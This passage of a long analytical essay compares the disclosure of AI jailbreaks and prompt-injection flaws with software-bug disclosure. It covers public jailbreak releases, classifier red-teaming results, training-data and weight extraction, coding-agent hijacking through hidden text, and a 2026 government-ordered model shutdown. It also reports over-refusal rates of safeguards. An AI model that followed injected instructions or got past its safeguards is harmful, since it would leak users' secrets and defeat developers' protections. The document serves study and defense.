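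### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known person practicing full disclosure of jailbreaks uses the name Pliny the Liberator. By 2024 Pliny was posting jailbreaks on X, often within hours of a model's release, and keeping a public collection of them on GitHub. Anyone could copy one and use it the same day. Zou and colleagues had given the companies a chance to prepare, but the companies usually learned of Pliny's jailbreaks at the same time as the public.

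In May 2024 Pliny released "Godmode", a version of ChatGPT with a jailbreak built in, made with OpenAI's tool for customizing the chatbot. Like Back Orifice, it had a memorable name and required no skill to use. OpenAI soon removed it and told the news site Futurism that Godmode had violated the company's policies.

That was much faster than the eight months or more that the oldest of the top five jailbreaks had stayed online. But removing a customized chatbot does not change the underlying model, so the removal is not evidence that OpenAI had made the model more resistant. Anyone who still had the jailbreak could try it elsewhere. A developer can respond quickly to a public embarrassment by taking down whatever is causing it, but Microsoft had no equivalent option with pwdump.

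### Why a jailbreak is hard to patch

When eEye reported its flaw in IIS, Microsoft's programmers could find the mistake in the code, correct it and check that the exploit no longer worked. Developers cannot fix a jailbreak this way because the model has no faulty line of code to correct. They train the model on examples of what to refuse, and the model generalizes from them to new requests. CNAS describes the result as a boundary between requests the model answers and requests it refuses. More and better examples make the boundary more accurate, but some requests will always fall on the wrong side.

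Blocking one wording of a jailbreak therefore leaves its variants usable. An attacker needs only one that works, so a high refusal rate for single attempts gives less protection than it seems to. In a test that OpenAI published in September 2026, its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 percent of a set of jailbreaks meant to get help with hacking. If ten such jailbreaks each had an independent 91.5 percent chance of failing, Astra would refuse all ten only 41 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI ran this test without its classifiers, so an attacker's real chance of success is probably much lower than these figures imply.

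The obvious remedy is to refuse anything that looks suspicious, but this also blocks some legitimate requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, includes a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 83 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also refused almost 5 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent for Sol. CNAS reports that Anthropic also made the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model deliberately cautious, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests.

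A software patch can also break something, but it usually causes customers no further trouble once the vendor has fixed the mistake. A strict classifier, by contrast, may refuse a biology student's innocent question every time.

But AI developers can get a fix to users much more easily than Microsoft could. Six weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw that Code Red used, only about a third of the infected machines had the patch. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards there, and every user gets the new version with their next request, unless the company keeps older versions available to programmers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

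The developer of a hosted model can also watch someone look for a jailbreak, because that person has to practice on the developer's servers. OpenAI says that repeated attempts to get dangerous help can lead it to restrict or ban the account. Mudge, by contrast, could test Windows passwords on a computer in Boston without Microsoft knowing.

A jailbreak that works may also leave the attacker with a less capable model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who all work at Anthropic, gave the company's Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions. It normally answered 74 percent correctly, but only 32 percent under one jailbreak and 49 percent under another. This did not reassure them much, because the gap between the two jailbreaks suggested to them that attackers could find others that reduced the model's capability less.

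A developer gives up most of these advantages when it releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It cannot recall downloaded copies or see how people use them. According to a talk summary in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found models with released weights about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. In 2023 some open models hardly needed jailbreaking. Dolly, an open model from Databricks, answered 86 percent of the forbidden questions that Shen and colleagues asked it without a jailbreak.

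### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic described its first system of safety classifiers against universal jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. The system added 23 percent to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary requests, which made it hard to use in a product.

Cunningham and colleagues attacked that design themselves and found jailbreaks that worked because each classifier checked only half of the exchange. They replaced both with a single classifier that checks the request and answer together. To save money, the final version first runs a very cheap check of the model's internal activity and sends only about 5.5 percent of exchanges on to a full classifier.

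Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version. They had to find one method that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI grader compared each answer with a checklist, and the answer counted as a success if it covered at least half as much as an unprotected model's answer. A jailbreak that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk flaw.

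| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Of these, worked on all eight questions | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. Filters can make jailbreaks much harder to find, so Zou and colleagues were too pessimistic on this point.

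The figures are weaker evidence that the final version was the strongest of the four. If it had been no better than the two-stage version, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 high-risk flaws on average, and the testers would have had an almost 50 percent chance of finding one or none. If it had been only as good as the original pair of classifiers, that chance would still have been about 12 percent. These estimates assume that every attempt was equally likely to succeed, which is only roughly true. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments during the testing.

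Nobody in the paid program found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage version. But expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A different group might have done the same with the final version, which is a further reason for caution.

The reductions in computation and in refusals of ordinary requests are more certain. The final version added only about 3.5 percent as much computation as the original pair did. It refused about one ordinary request in 2,000, while the 2025 system had refused about one in 260. Making a given classifier stricter will block more harmless requests, but a better classifier can stop more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests. However, most of the drop in refusals came before the redesign, since the version of the original pair that Anthropic used for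 comparison already refused only about one ordinary request in 1,400.

### Hours needed to break the safeguards

UK AISI has tested models from several developers, so its results depend less on any one company's methods. By December 2025 it had jailbroken every model it had tested, according to Davies. But the time required had risen, in some cases from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison.

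These gains were uneven. Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. The developers had evidently protected the subjects they considered most dangerous and left much of the rest unchanged. Ten minutes was still an improvement on 2023. That year, a program written by Zou and colleagues failed to get some requests past GPT-3.5, and one of the researchers then got nearly all of them through by spending at most 30 seconds rewording each one.

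In April 2026, UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI says in its safety report for the model that it then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked, because OpenAI had misconfigured the copy it provided. OpenAI also reported that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified.

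The next models did no better by this measure. CNAS reports that in June UK AISI broke the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's report by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and blocked them before the launch.

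Safeguards may still have been improving when the time needed to find a jailbreak was about six hours, because attackers were improving too. In February 2026 UK AISI published a new automated method, which CNAS credits with making jailbreaks easier to find again. A safeguard that takes six hours to break with better tools may be stronger than one that takes seven hours without them. The time also depends on the subject, the testers' skill and how much the developer shows them, so small differences mean little.

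The largest recorded improvement came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI tested three generations of its models on a fixed set of known jailbreaks and reported how often each model refused.

| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
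| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The table exaggerates how weak the earlier models were, because OpenAI tested them on jailbreaks that other AI systems had written to defeat them and switched off the classifiers that protect the models in normal use. Astra's scores could have exaggerated its strength if OpenAI had merely trained it to recognize these particular jailbreaks, as it seems to have done with GPT-3.5 in 2023. To guard against that, OpenAI took half of the jailbreaks from an attacking system that it had not used in training.

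Four private companies also tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on. They could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary attacker would not know. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required unlocking forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI took steps against them. It still thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this kind.

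### What drove the improvement

Most of the evidence suggests that greater capability alone does not make a model much better at recognizing and resisting jailbreaks. Davies found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and attributed the gains to developers' work on safeguards. OpenAI's figures also support this. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but refused the known jailbreaks no more reliably overall. Refusals became more reliable with Astra, after OpenAI had introduced new training methods.

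In much of that work, developers attacked their own models or asked others to do so. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip, on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It reported another 200,000 for one part of its testing of Astra. According to OpenAI's account of their collaboration, it also gave UK AISI access that someone posting jailbreaks on X would not have: unreleased versions of its biological safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse.

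In several cases, developers clearly made repairs because of a test. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers after breaking the old ones, and OpenAI updated the safeguards on GPT-5.5 after UK AISI defeated them. No published jailbreak is as clearly linked to a repair, except possibly those that stopped working in November 2023.

Developers' published commitments help to explain why they paid for so much testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at each one. In August 2026, after concluding that Astra might reach the highest level for hacking, OpenAI expanded its testing of the safeguards and paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company also delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. Growing capability did matter here, because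 it brought the model to a level at which OpenAI had promised to do more. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself and decides when a model has reached a level, so the commitment depends on OpenAI's willingness to keep it.

Developers rarely credit jailbreaks published by outsiders. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic thank their paid testers, HackerOne, UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI. OpenAI attributes its progress to training and to internal and external testing. Neither credits a jailbreak that someone posted online. The Anthropic team does cite other researchers' published work on defenses, including a method closely related to its first check, which uses little compute.

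Public jailbreaks may have influenced developers who didn't credit them. Microsoft didn't credit the L0pht in 1997 either, though it had released fixes aimed at the flaws the group's tools exposed. OpenAI tests each new model against earlier jailbreaks, some of which may have come from public posts. Developers also have a reason not to give credit, since thanking someone who gave them no warning would encourage others to do the same. Zou and colleagues may have helped make automated attacks a normal part of testing, though OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have adopted them anyway.

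Another reason to expect publication to affect AI developers less than it affected Microsoft is that a jailbreak mostly endangers third parties, whereas Code Red hurt Microsoft's own customers, who could take their business elsewhere. Some of an AI developer's customers want the jailbreak, and many are annoyed by the refusals that stricter safeguards cause, so a company that listened only to its customers might well choose weaker safeguards.

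OpenAI did the reverse with Astra. It warned that the safeguards would at first hinder legitimate users more than it ultimately intended, and that extra checks could slow or stop even work unrelated to hacking. Fear of a serious attack, the company's own commitments and fear of the government are better explanations for that choice than customer demand. Less than three months earlier, a reported jailbreak had led US officials to restrict Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had shut off public access to it.

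## Flaws in AI products that were fixed like software bugs

A jailbreak mostly endangers third parties, but other flaws in AI products endanger users or the developer. Researchers have reported these flaws much as they report software bugs, by telling the developer privately and publishing after a wait, and developers have fixed many of them within weeks. The fixes worked best when the fault was in the software around the model. When the model itself was at fault, developers usually blocked one way of exploiting the flaw without removing its cause.

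### Training data in ChatGPT

In July 2023 a group of researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, found a way to make OpenAI's ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data, which can include private information. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. The researchers confirmed the passages by matching them against nine terabytes of internet text, and estimated that a bigger budget would yield over ten times as many.

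They discovered the flaw on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30 and then waited 90 days, as Project Zero does, before publishing. In early August, before OpenAI heard of the flaw, several other people came across the same odd behavior and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but they did not realize that the text came from the training data.

After three months, Nasr and colleagues believed it was safe to publish because OpenAI had had time to deal with the method and, as far as they knew, it worked on only one commercial model, GPT-3.5. Their disclosure statement does not describe any change OpenAI made, so the case is better evidence of how the researchers behaved than of how OpenAI responded.

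Blocking the method would have left the memorized training data in the model. GPT-3.5 had seemed about 50 times as private as any earlier model, and the researchers suspected this was because OpenAI had trained it to act as a helpful assistant. Their method made it give out training data 150 times as often as it did in normal use. The assistant training had evidently taught the model not to repeat memorized text, but had not removed that text. Removing it would presumably have required OpenAI to train a new model, which is far more work than correcting a mistake in IIS. The researchers also warned other companies not to use language models where privacy matters without extreme safeguards. Those companies could act on the warning whatever OpenAI did.

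### Part of a model for $20

Developers usually keep a commercial model's weights secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that an ordinary paying customer could recover a small part of them, the model's final layer. They extracted this layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The extraction also revealed each model's width, which is a clue to its total size. For GPT-3.5 they measured only the width, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost less than $2,000.

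The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models, worked with the company to confirm the results, and then deleted the data. They privately told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. By the time they published in March 2024, OpenAI and Google had changed the interfaces through which programmers use their models, in ways that blocked the attack or made it more expensive. Neither company had to retrain a model, because the attack relied on optional features of the interface.

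No one needed to threaten the companies, because the stolen information was their own. In the Carnegie Mellon model, they bore the whole loss and so had a strong reason to act quickly. They were also unusually easy to reach, since several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The researchers' reports, like David LeBlanc's to Microsoft in the 1990s, went to people who would understand them. An outsider with the same discovery might have waited longer for an answer.

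### The month-of-bugs campaigns of 2006 and 2007

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, tested what strangers could expect in 2025, using a format that hackers had made popular almost twenty years earlier. HD Moore, co-founder of the exploit-testing toolkit Metasploit, published a web browser flaw every day in July 2006. Naraine (2006) wrote in *A Browser Flaw a Day Keeps Hackers at Play* that Moore had been stockpiling them. Moore chose examples that showed a flaw existed without giving a direct route to taking over a computer.

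Schneier's *A Month of Browser Bugs* (2006) reported that 25 of the 31 flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The count partly reflects where Moore looked. According to InternetNews' *The Month of The Browser Bugs Begins*, Moore said he had told Microsoft about one of the flaws on March 6, but it still had no patch when he published it in early July.

A hacker known as LMH followed with a Month of Kernel Bugs late in 2006, and then, with Kevin Finisterre, a Month of Apple Bugs in January 2007. *Month of Bugs Targets Apple* (Naraine, 2007) described the Apple campaign as an attempt to embarrass the company into fixing flaws faster. The two published their findings without telling Apple first. According to MacRumors' *Month Of Apple Bugs* (2006), LMH admitted that this might make the average Mac user less safe for a while but expected it to improve the system's security in the long run.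 eWeek found that Mac software developers generally liked the goal but had doubts about the method.

### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, in August 2025, kept the daily schedule but went back to telling developers first. Most of the flaws were in coding agents, products that let an AI model write and run software with little supervision. Nearly all involved prompt injection, in which text hidden in material an AI system reads makes it act against its user. A programmer who asked an agent to look at somebody else's project might lose passwords or control of the whole computer to an attacker.

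Rehberger wrote in his blog announcement, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), that many vendors had fixed their flaws quickly, some within days, while others had ignored his reports for months. One aim of the series was to expose unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action" (Embrace The Red, *The Month of AI Bugs*, 2025).

The table covers eleven of the developers. The dates come from Rehberger's posts and, for Amazon, partly from the company's own advisory.

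| Developer and product | Reported | Acknowledged | State at publication | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | May 26, 2025 | Quickly | Fixed June 6 | |
| Sourcegraph, Amp (three flaws) | June 14 and early July | Quickly | Fixed | |
| Cursor | June 30 | Within a week | Fixed; released July 29 | Similar flaw listed in October |
| Amazon, Q Developer and Kiro | July 5 for Q Developer | After some delay | Fixed between July 17 and August 8 | Public advisory October 7 |
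| Microsoft, GitHub Copilot | June 29 | Yes | Fixed the same day, August 12 | |
| Google, Jules | May 21 | Yes | Not entirely fixed | |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | October 2024 | Not stated | No confirmed fix | |
| Cognition, Devin | April 6 | Within days | No answer about a fix | |
| Windsurf | May 30 | Within days | Unfixed | Promised fixes, without a date |
| All Hands AI, OpenHands | March 13 | After a public complaint | Unfixed | Replied on publication day |
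| Cline | Not stated | Not stated | Unfixed | |

The first four developers fixed their flaws before the public heard of them. Rehberger noted in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* that Anthropic took eleven days, and it had finished almost two months before the series began. Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the Copilot flaw and would patch it by August, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. At least one other researcher had independently reported that flaw, and another seems to have found it too, so the embargo on it can't have been very secure.

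The slow developers behaved more like Oracle. Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's first report on Devin within days, but had answered none of his later questions after 120 days (Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*). All Hands AI did not respond until Rehberger complained publicly that nobody was dealing with security reports. He cut the flaw from a conference talk in March because there was no fix, then waited until August to publish. The company replied that day, though in Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* he conceded that an email he had sent the day before might have prompted the reply.

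Windsurf got in touch only after the series had started and said it would work on fixes. In Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, Rehberger left out the text of the attack because the flaws were still unfixed, and he did the same for ChatGPT. These posts warned users without giving attackers a finished exploit, much as Michael Lynn had done with Cisco's routers.

So publication brought replies from at least one developer and perhaps two, but Rehberger reported no fix from either. Publication had its clearest effect on Amazon, which had already fixed its flaws. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger wrote that Amazon planned no public advisory or CVE entry. About two months later, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, issued an advisory anyway, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). AWS began it with "We are aware of blog posts by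 Embrace The Red", told customers which versions were safe, and thanked Rehberger and two other finders.

### Why some developers left the flaws open

Halfway through the month, the programmer Simon Willison suggested an explanation in *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), writing that most of the unfixed flaws seemed to be ones where a fix would make the product much less useful. Amazon's fixes, for example, made its agent ask the user before running certain commands. That is a small interruption for a programmer sitting at the keyboard, but Devin's customers pay for an agent that works while they do something else.

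This explains some of the delays, but not all. Jules, OpenHands, Windsurf and Cline all had a type of leak that Microsoft had fixed in Copilot the year before. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* that it "can be fixed quite easily", but Google took Jules out of its test phase before it had fully fixed the weaknesses. Company size doesn't explain the pattern either, since Sourcegraph and Cursor are much smaller than Google and OpenAI but were faster than both. Priorities are a likelier reason. Rehberger complained that some developers kept adding risky abilities to their agents instead of fixing existing flaws.

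Some fixed flaws also came back. Cursor's July fix was to a feature for drawing diagrams, and in October INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) listed a leak through the same feature in later versions. Rehberger said in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* that he had first reported the root cause of OpenAI's flaw more than two years earlier, and that it had become more serious as ChatGPT gained access to more of a user's past conversations.

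### Reports after August 2025

Developers still fix many of the flaws that outsiders report. In November 2025 the security company Tenable published seven flaws in ChatGPT, some of which OpenAI had fixed, according to The Hacker News (2025). Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* reported that OpenAI also improved the safety check that Rehberger had got around. But Tenable had sent OpenAI its own report in April 2025, so Rehberger's public post may have had nothing to do with the improvement.

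Google's responses to reports varied. After Tenable reported a leak of personal data from Gemini in April 2025, Google paid for the report within a week and later went back to an earlier version of the model. It fixed another flaw, in a Gemini tool for programmers, in about four weeks, but took from June to November to fix one in its product for businesses, as SC Media reported. In October it declined to fix a weakness that let attackers hide instructions to Gemini in emails and calendar invitations. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reported that Google considered such attacks social engineering, meaning that they trick people rather than exploit a flaw.

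Microsoft gave Tenable a similar answer about GitHub Copilot. It said the problem was not a security issue because an existing feature, which asks users whether they trust a project, should prevent it (Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*). This resembles its 1998 argument that Back Orifice required a user to be tricked first. The argument is weaker for an AI agent, because much of its work involves looking through other people's material.

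In 2026 a dispute began over fixes that developers kept quiet. The researcher Aonan Guan had hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft through text on GitHub. According to daily.dev, Anthropic paid a bug bounty (a reward for reporting a flaw) of $100, Microsoft's GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum, but none issued an advisory or a CVE entry. People using older versions therefore had no way to know they were at risk.

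Other fixes that year were public. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in a version of Claude Code that runs on GitHub. The flaw could have exposed secret keys, and Anthropic had already fixed it in version 2.1.128. Microsoft began looking for flaws after noticing people attempting prompt injection in public projects. It called its report "responsible disclosure", a term it had dropped in 2010.

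Amazon had become more open by then. It published CVE entries for two flaws in Q Developer and thanked the security company Wiz for working with it (AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*). In August it published another entry, for a flaw in one of its tools that attackers could reach by prompt injection (AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026)). A year earlier it had planned to publish nothing about Rehberger's reports. The embarrassment of 2025 may have contributed to the change, though Amazon could also have been belatedly applying its usual practice for other software.

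Cline is the best evidence that publicity can fail. Around the time of Rehberger's post, the security company Mindgard reported a similar leak to Cline. Mindgard published its findings twelve weeks later, on November 18, in *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025). Cline had not responded to repeated attempts to coordinate, according to Cyber Security News. Windsurf's promises don't seem to have solved its problems either, since Positive Technologies listed a 2026 prompt injection flaw in Windsurf for which it knew of no fix (*PT-2026-33069*).

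### Where prompt injection resists a fix

The flaws that developers fixed resembled ordinary bugs in three ways. The victims were customers who lost passwords or companies that lost secrets, so someone with influence over the developer had reason to complain. Researchers could show that an attack worked by checking whether the stolen data arrived, whereas it is harder to decide whether a jailbroken model's answer is dangerous enough to count. Developers could also fix the flaw by changing part of the product, such as a setting, a permission or an interface, without retraining the model, which is seldom possible with a jailbreak.

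The part of a prompt injection flaw that developers can fix like a software bug is usually the route by which data leaves or a command runs. The weakness that lets an attacker take control is in the model. An ordinary program can copy a document without obeying anything written in it, but a language model has to interpret the words to summarize them, and it cannot reliably tell which words are instructions from its user. Training makes it less likely to obey the wrong instructions, but Rehberger wrote that there is no deterministic fix, meaning one that works every time, so developers have to limit what the model can do once it has been fooled.

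A software fix can stop a data leak without making the model harder to fool. In 2024 Rehberger showed that a document could plant false memories in ChatGPT that then affected all of a user's later conversations. OpenAI stopped attackers from using the memories to steal data, but untrusted text remained a problem, according to the report quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*.

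Newer models have not solved this. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* described a January 2026 review of 78 studies, which found every tested coding agent vulnerable. Attacks that adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 85 percent of the time. Later in the year, AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reported a working exploit against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The exploit succeeded when a user asked the agent to check someone else's code for security flaws, a use that companies were advertising.

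Developers can make theft much harder by keeping an agent away from private data, untrusted text or the means of sending anything out. But an assistant that answers email needs all three. Asking the user to approve each risky step is a compromise, and it fails if people approve without reading or if the agent can change its own settings, as several of Rehberger's targets could. In Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger advised companies to treat agents as potential malicious insiders and to build real barriers around them. Willison (2026) came to much the same view in August 2026 after considering a Claude Code mode that asks for fewer approvals, and resolved to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

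## The Claude Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. Amazon reported the jailbreak to US officials instead of publishing it, and about a day later Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. It stayed off for more than two weeks. By comparison, no government stopped Microsoft from selling its IIS web server after the Code Red worm exploited a flaw in it in 2001.

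### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday, June 9. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic considered it better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for securing important software, could use it. Fable 5 was the public version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, and Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch.

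A source close to Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said that the company had told government officials about the model's upcoming release several times and that the officials had not objected.

Pliny the Liberator, who had posted jailbreaks of many earlier models, publicly claimed one for Fable 5 within two days. Anthropic does not mention the claim in its timeline of what followed.

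On Thursday evening, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Anthropic left them up, and at about 5:30 the White House sent a letter announcing export controls.

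The Commerce Department had barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including many of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone, and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. CNAS called this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

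On June 26 officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations. They lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day.

Ninety minutes is much shorter than the deadlines researchers give software vendors. Rain Forest Puppy allowed five working days just for a reply, and Project Zero allows seven days to patch a flaw that attackers are already using. But officials asked Anthropic to switch off a service, which is much quicker than repairing one.

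### Amazon's part

Amazon has explained very little. Its spokesperson told reporters that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share the details. That wording suggests officials approached Amazon, whereas Axios's sources said Amazon made the call. Both may have happened over the two days. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with White House officials.

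Fortune (2026) reported that, as of June 15, it was still unclear why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards and when it had first contacted Anthropic. The timing matters more for judging Amazon. If Anthropic had received the report and done nothing, Amazon was escalating, as finders have often done with slow vendors. If Amazon went to officials first, it skipped the private report that every version of coordinated disclosure starts with.

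Amazon's motives are hard to guess. It is a major investor in Anthropic and offers the company's models through its cloud service, so the shutdown hurt Amazon too. But it also develops its own AI models.

### Two accounts of June 12

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official said that the company's careless response had led to the controls. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X on Saturday that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". People close to Anthropic disputed nearly all of this.

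| Point in dispute | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| First contact on Friday | Officials spent hours early that day trying to get the model pulled | The government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline |
| What officials explained | They raised concerns and the company brushed them off | They gave no details of the threat |
| Reaching the company's leaders | Officials could not get hold of Amodei | Executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
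| Willingness to act | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
| What the jailbreak gave access to | The hacking abilities of Mythos | Simple flaws that other public models could also find |

Most of these details come from unnamed people with an obvious interest in blaming the other side. The two sides' accounts of Anthropic's willingness to act may differ less than they appear to. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. An official who wanted the model offline could easily have taken that as a refusal. Microsoft had also begun by denying that pwdump showed a flaw in Windows NT and released a fix about six weeks later, whereas Anthropic had an afternoon to change its mind.

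The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Axios described the order as part of a long-running battle between the administration and Anthropic over what the company's models can do and how people may use them. There were also reports that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

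### How serious the jailbreak was

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that it had seen the technique used to find "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. By June 30, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic had reported that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

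Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All the models tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Blocking this help in Fable protects hardly anyone if attackers can get it from a model that is already available.

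Katie Moussouris, who introduced Microsoft's coordinated disclosure policy in 2010 and now runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the officials' reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending software ask every day. She also wrote that they had needed a manual process to turn Fable's output into working test scripts. Because Anthropic chose to show her the report, she is not a wholly independent judge of it.

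The government's side described a much more serious problem. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos, while Axios's sources spoke only of "portions" of Mythos. Neither outlet described any test that would support the claim.

Anthropic published test results only for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. They show that those answers were harmless, but not what else the same technique might have produced. This would hardly matter with a software flaw, because an attacker who can run one command of their own can usually run others. Even eEye's harmless proof of concept for IIS would have shown that an attacker could take full control. But a jailbreak that gets a harmless answer may fail on a dangerous request, because the classifiers check that request too, so someone has to try dangerous requests to find out.

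CAISI, the U.S. Commerce Department's AI testing center, did test the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had examined both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, published on the day the controls ended. If it is fair, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as a threat to national security.

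Officials also had earlier reason to know that people could get past Fable's safeguards, because Anthropic had reported in the model's safety documentation that UK AISI had broken them. Anthropic still wrote on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, so it presumably did not consider UK AISI's methods universal.

On June 26, CNAS wrote that the severity "remains contested". Information released since then mostly favors Anthropic, although the government may have had evidence it did not publish.

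### What Anthropic changed

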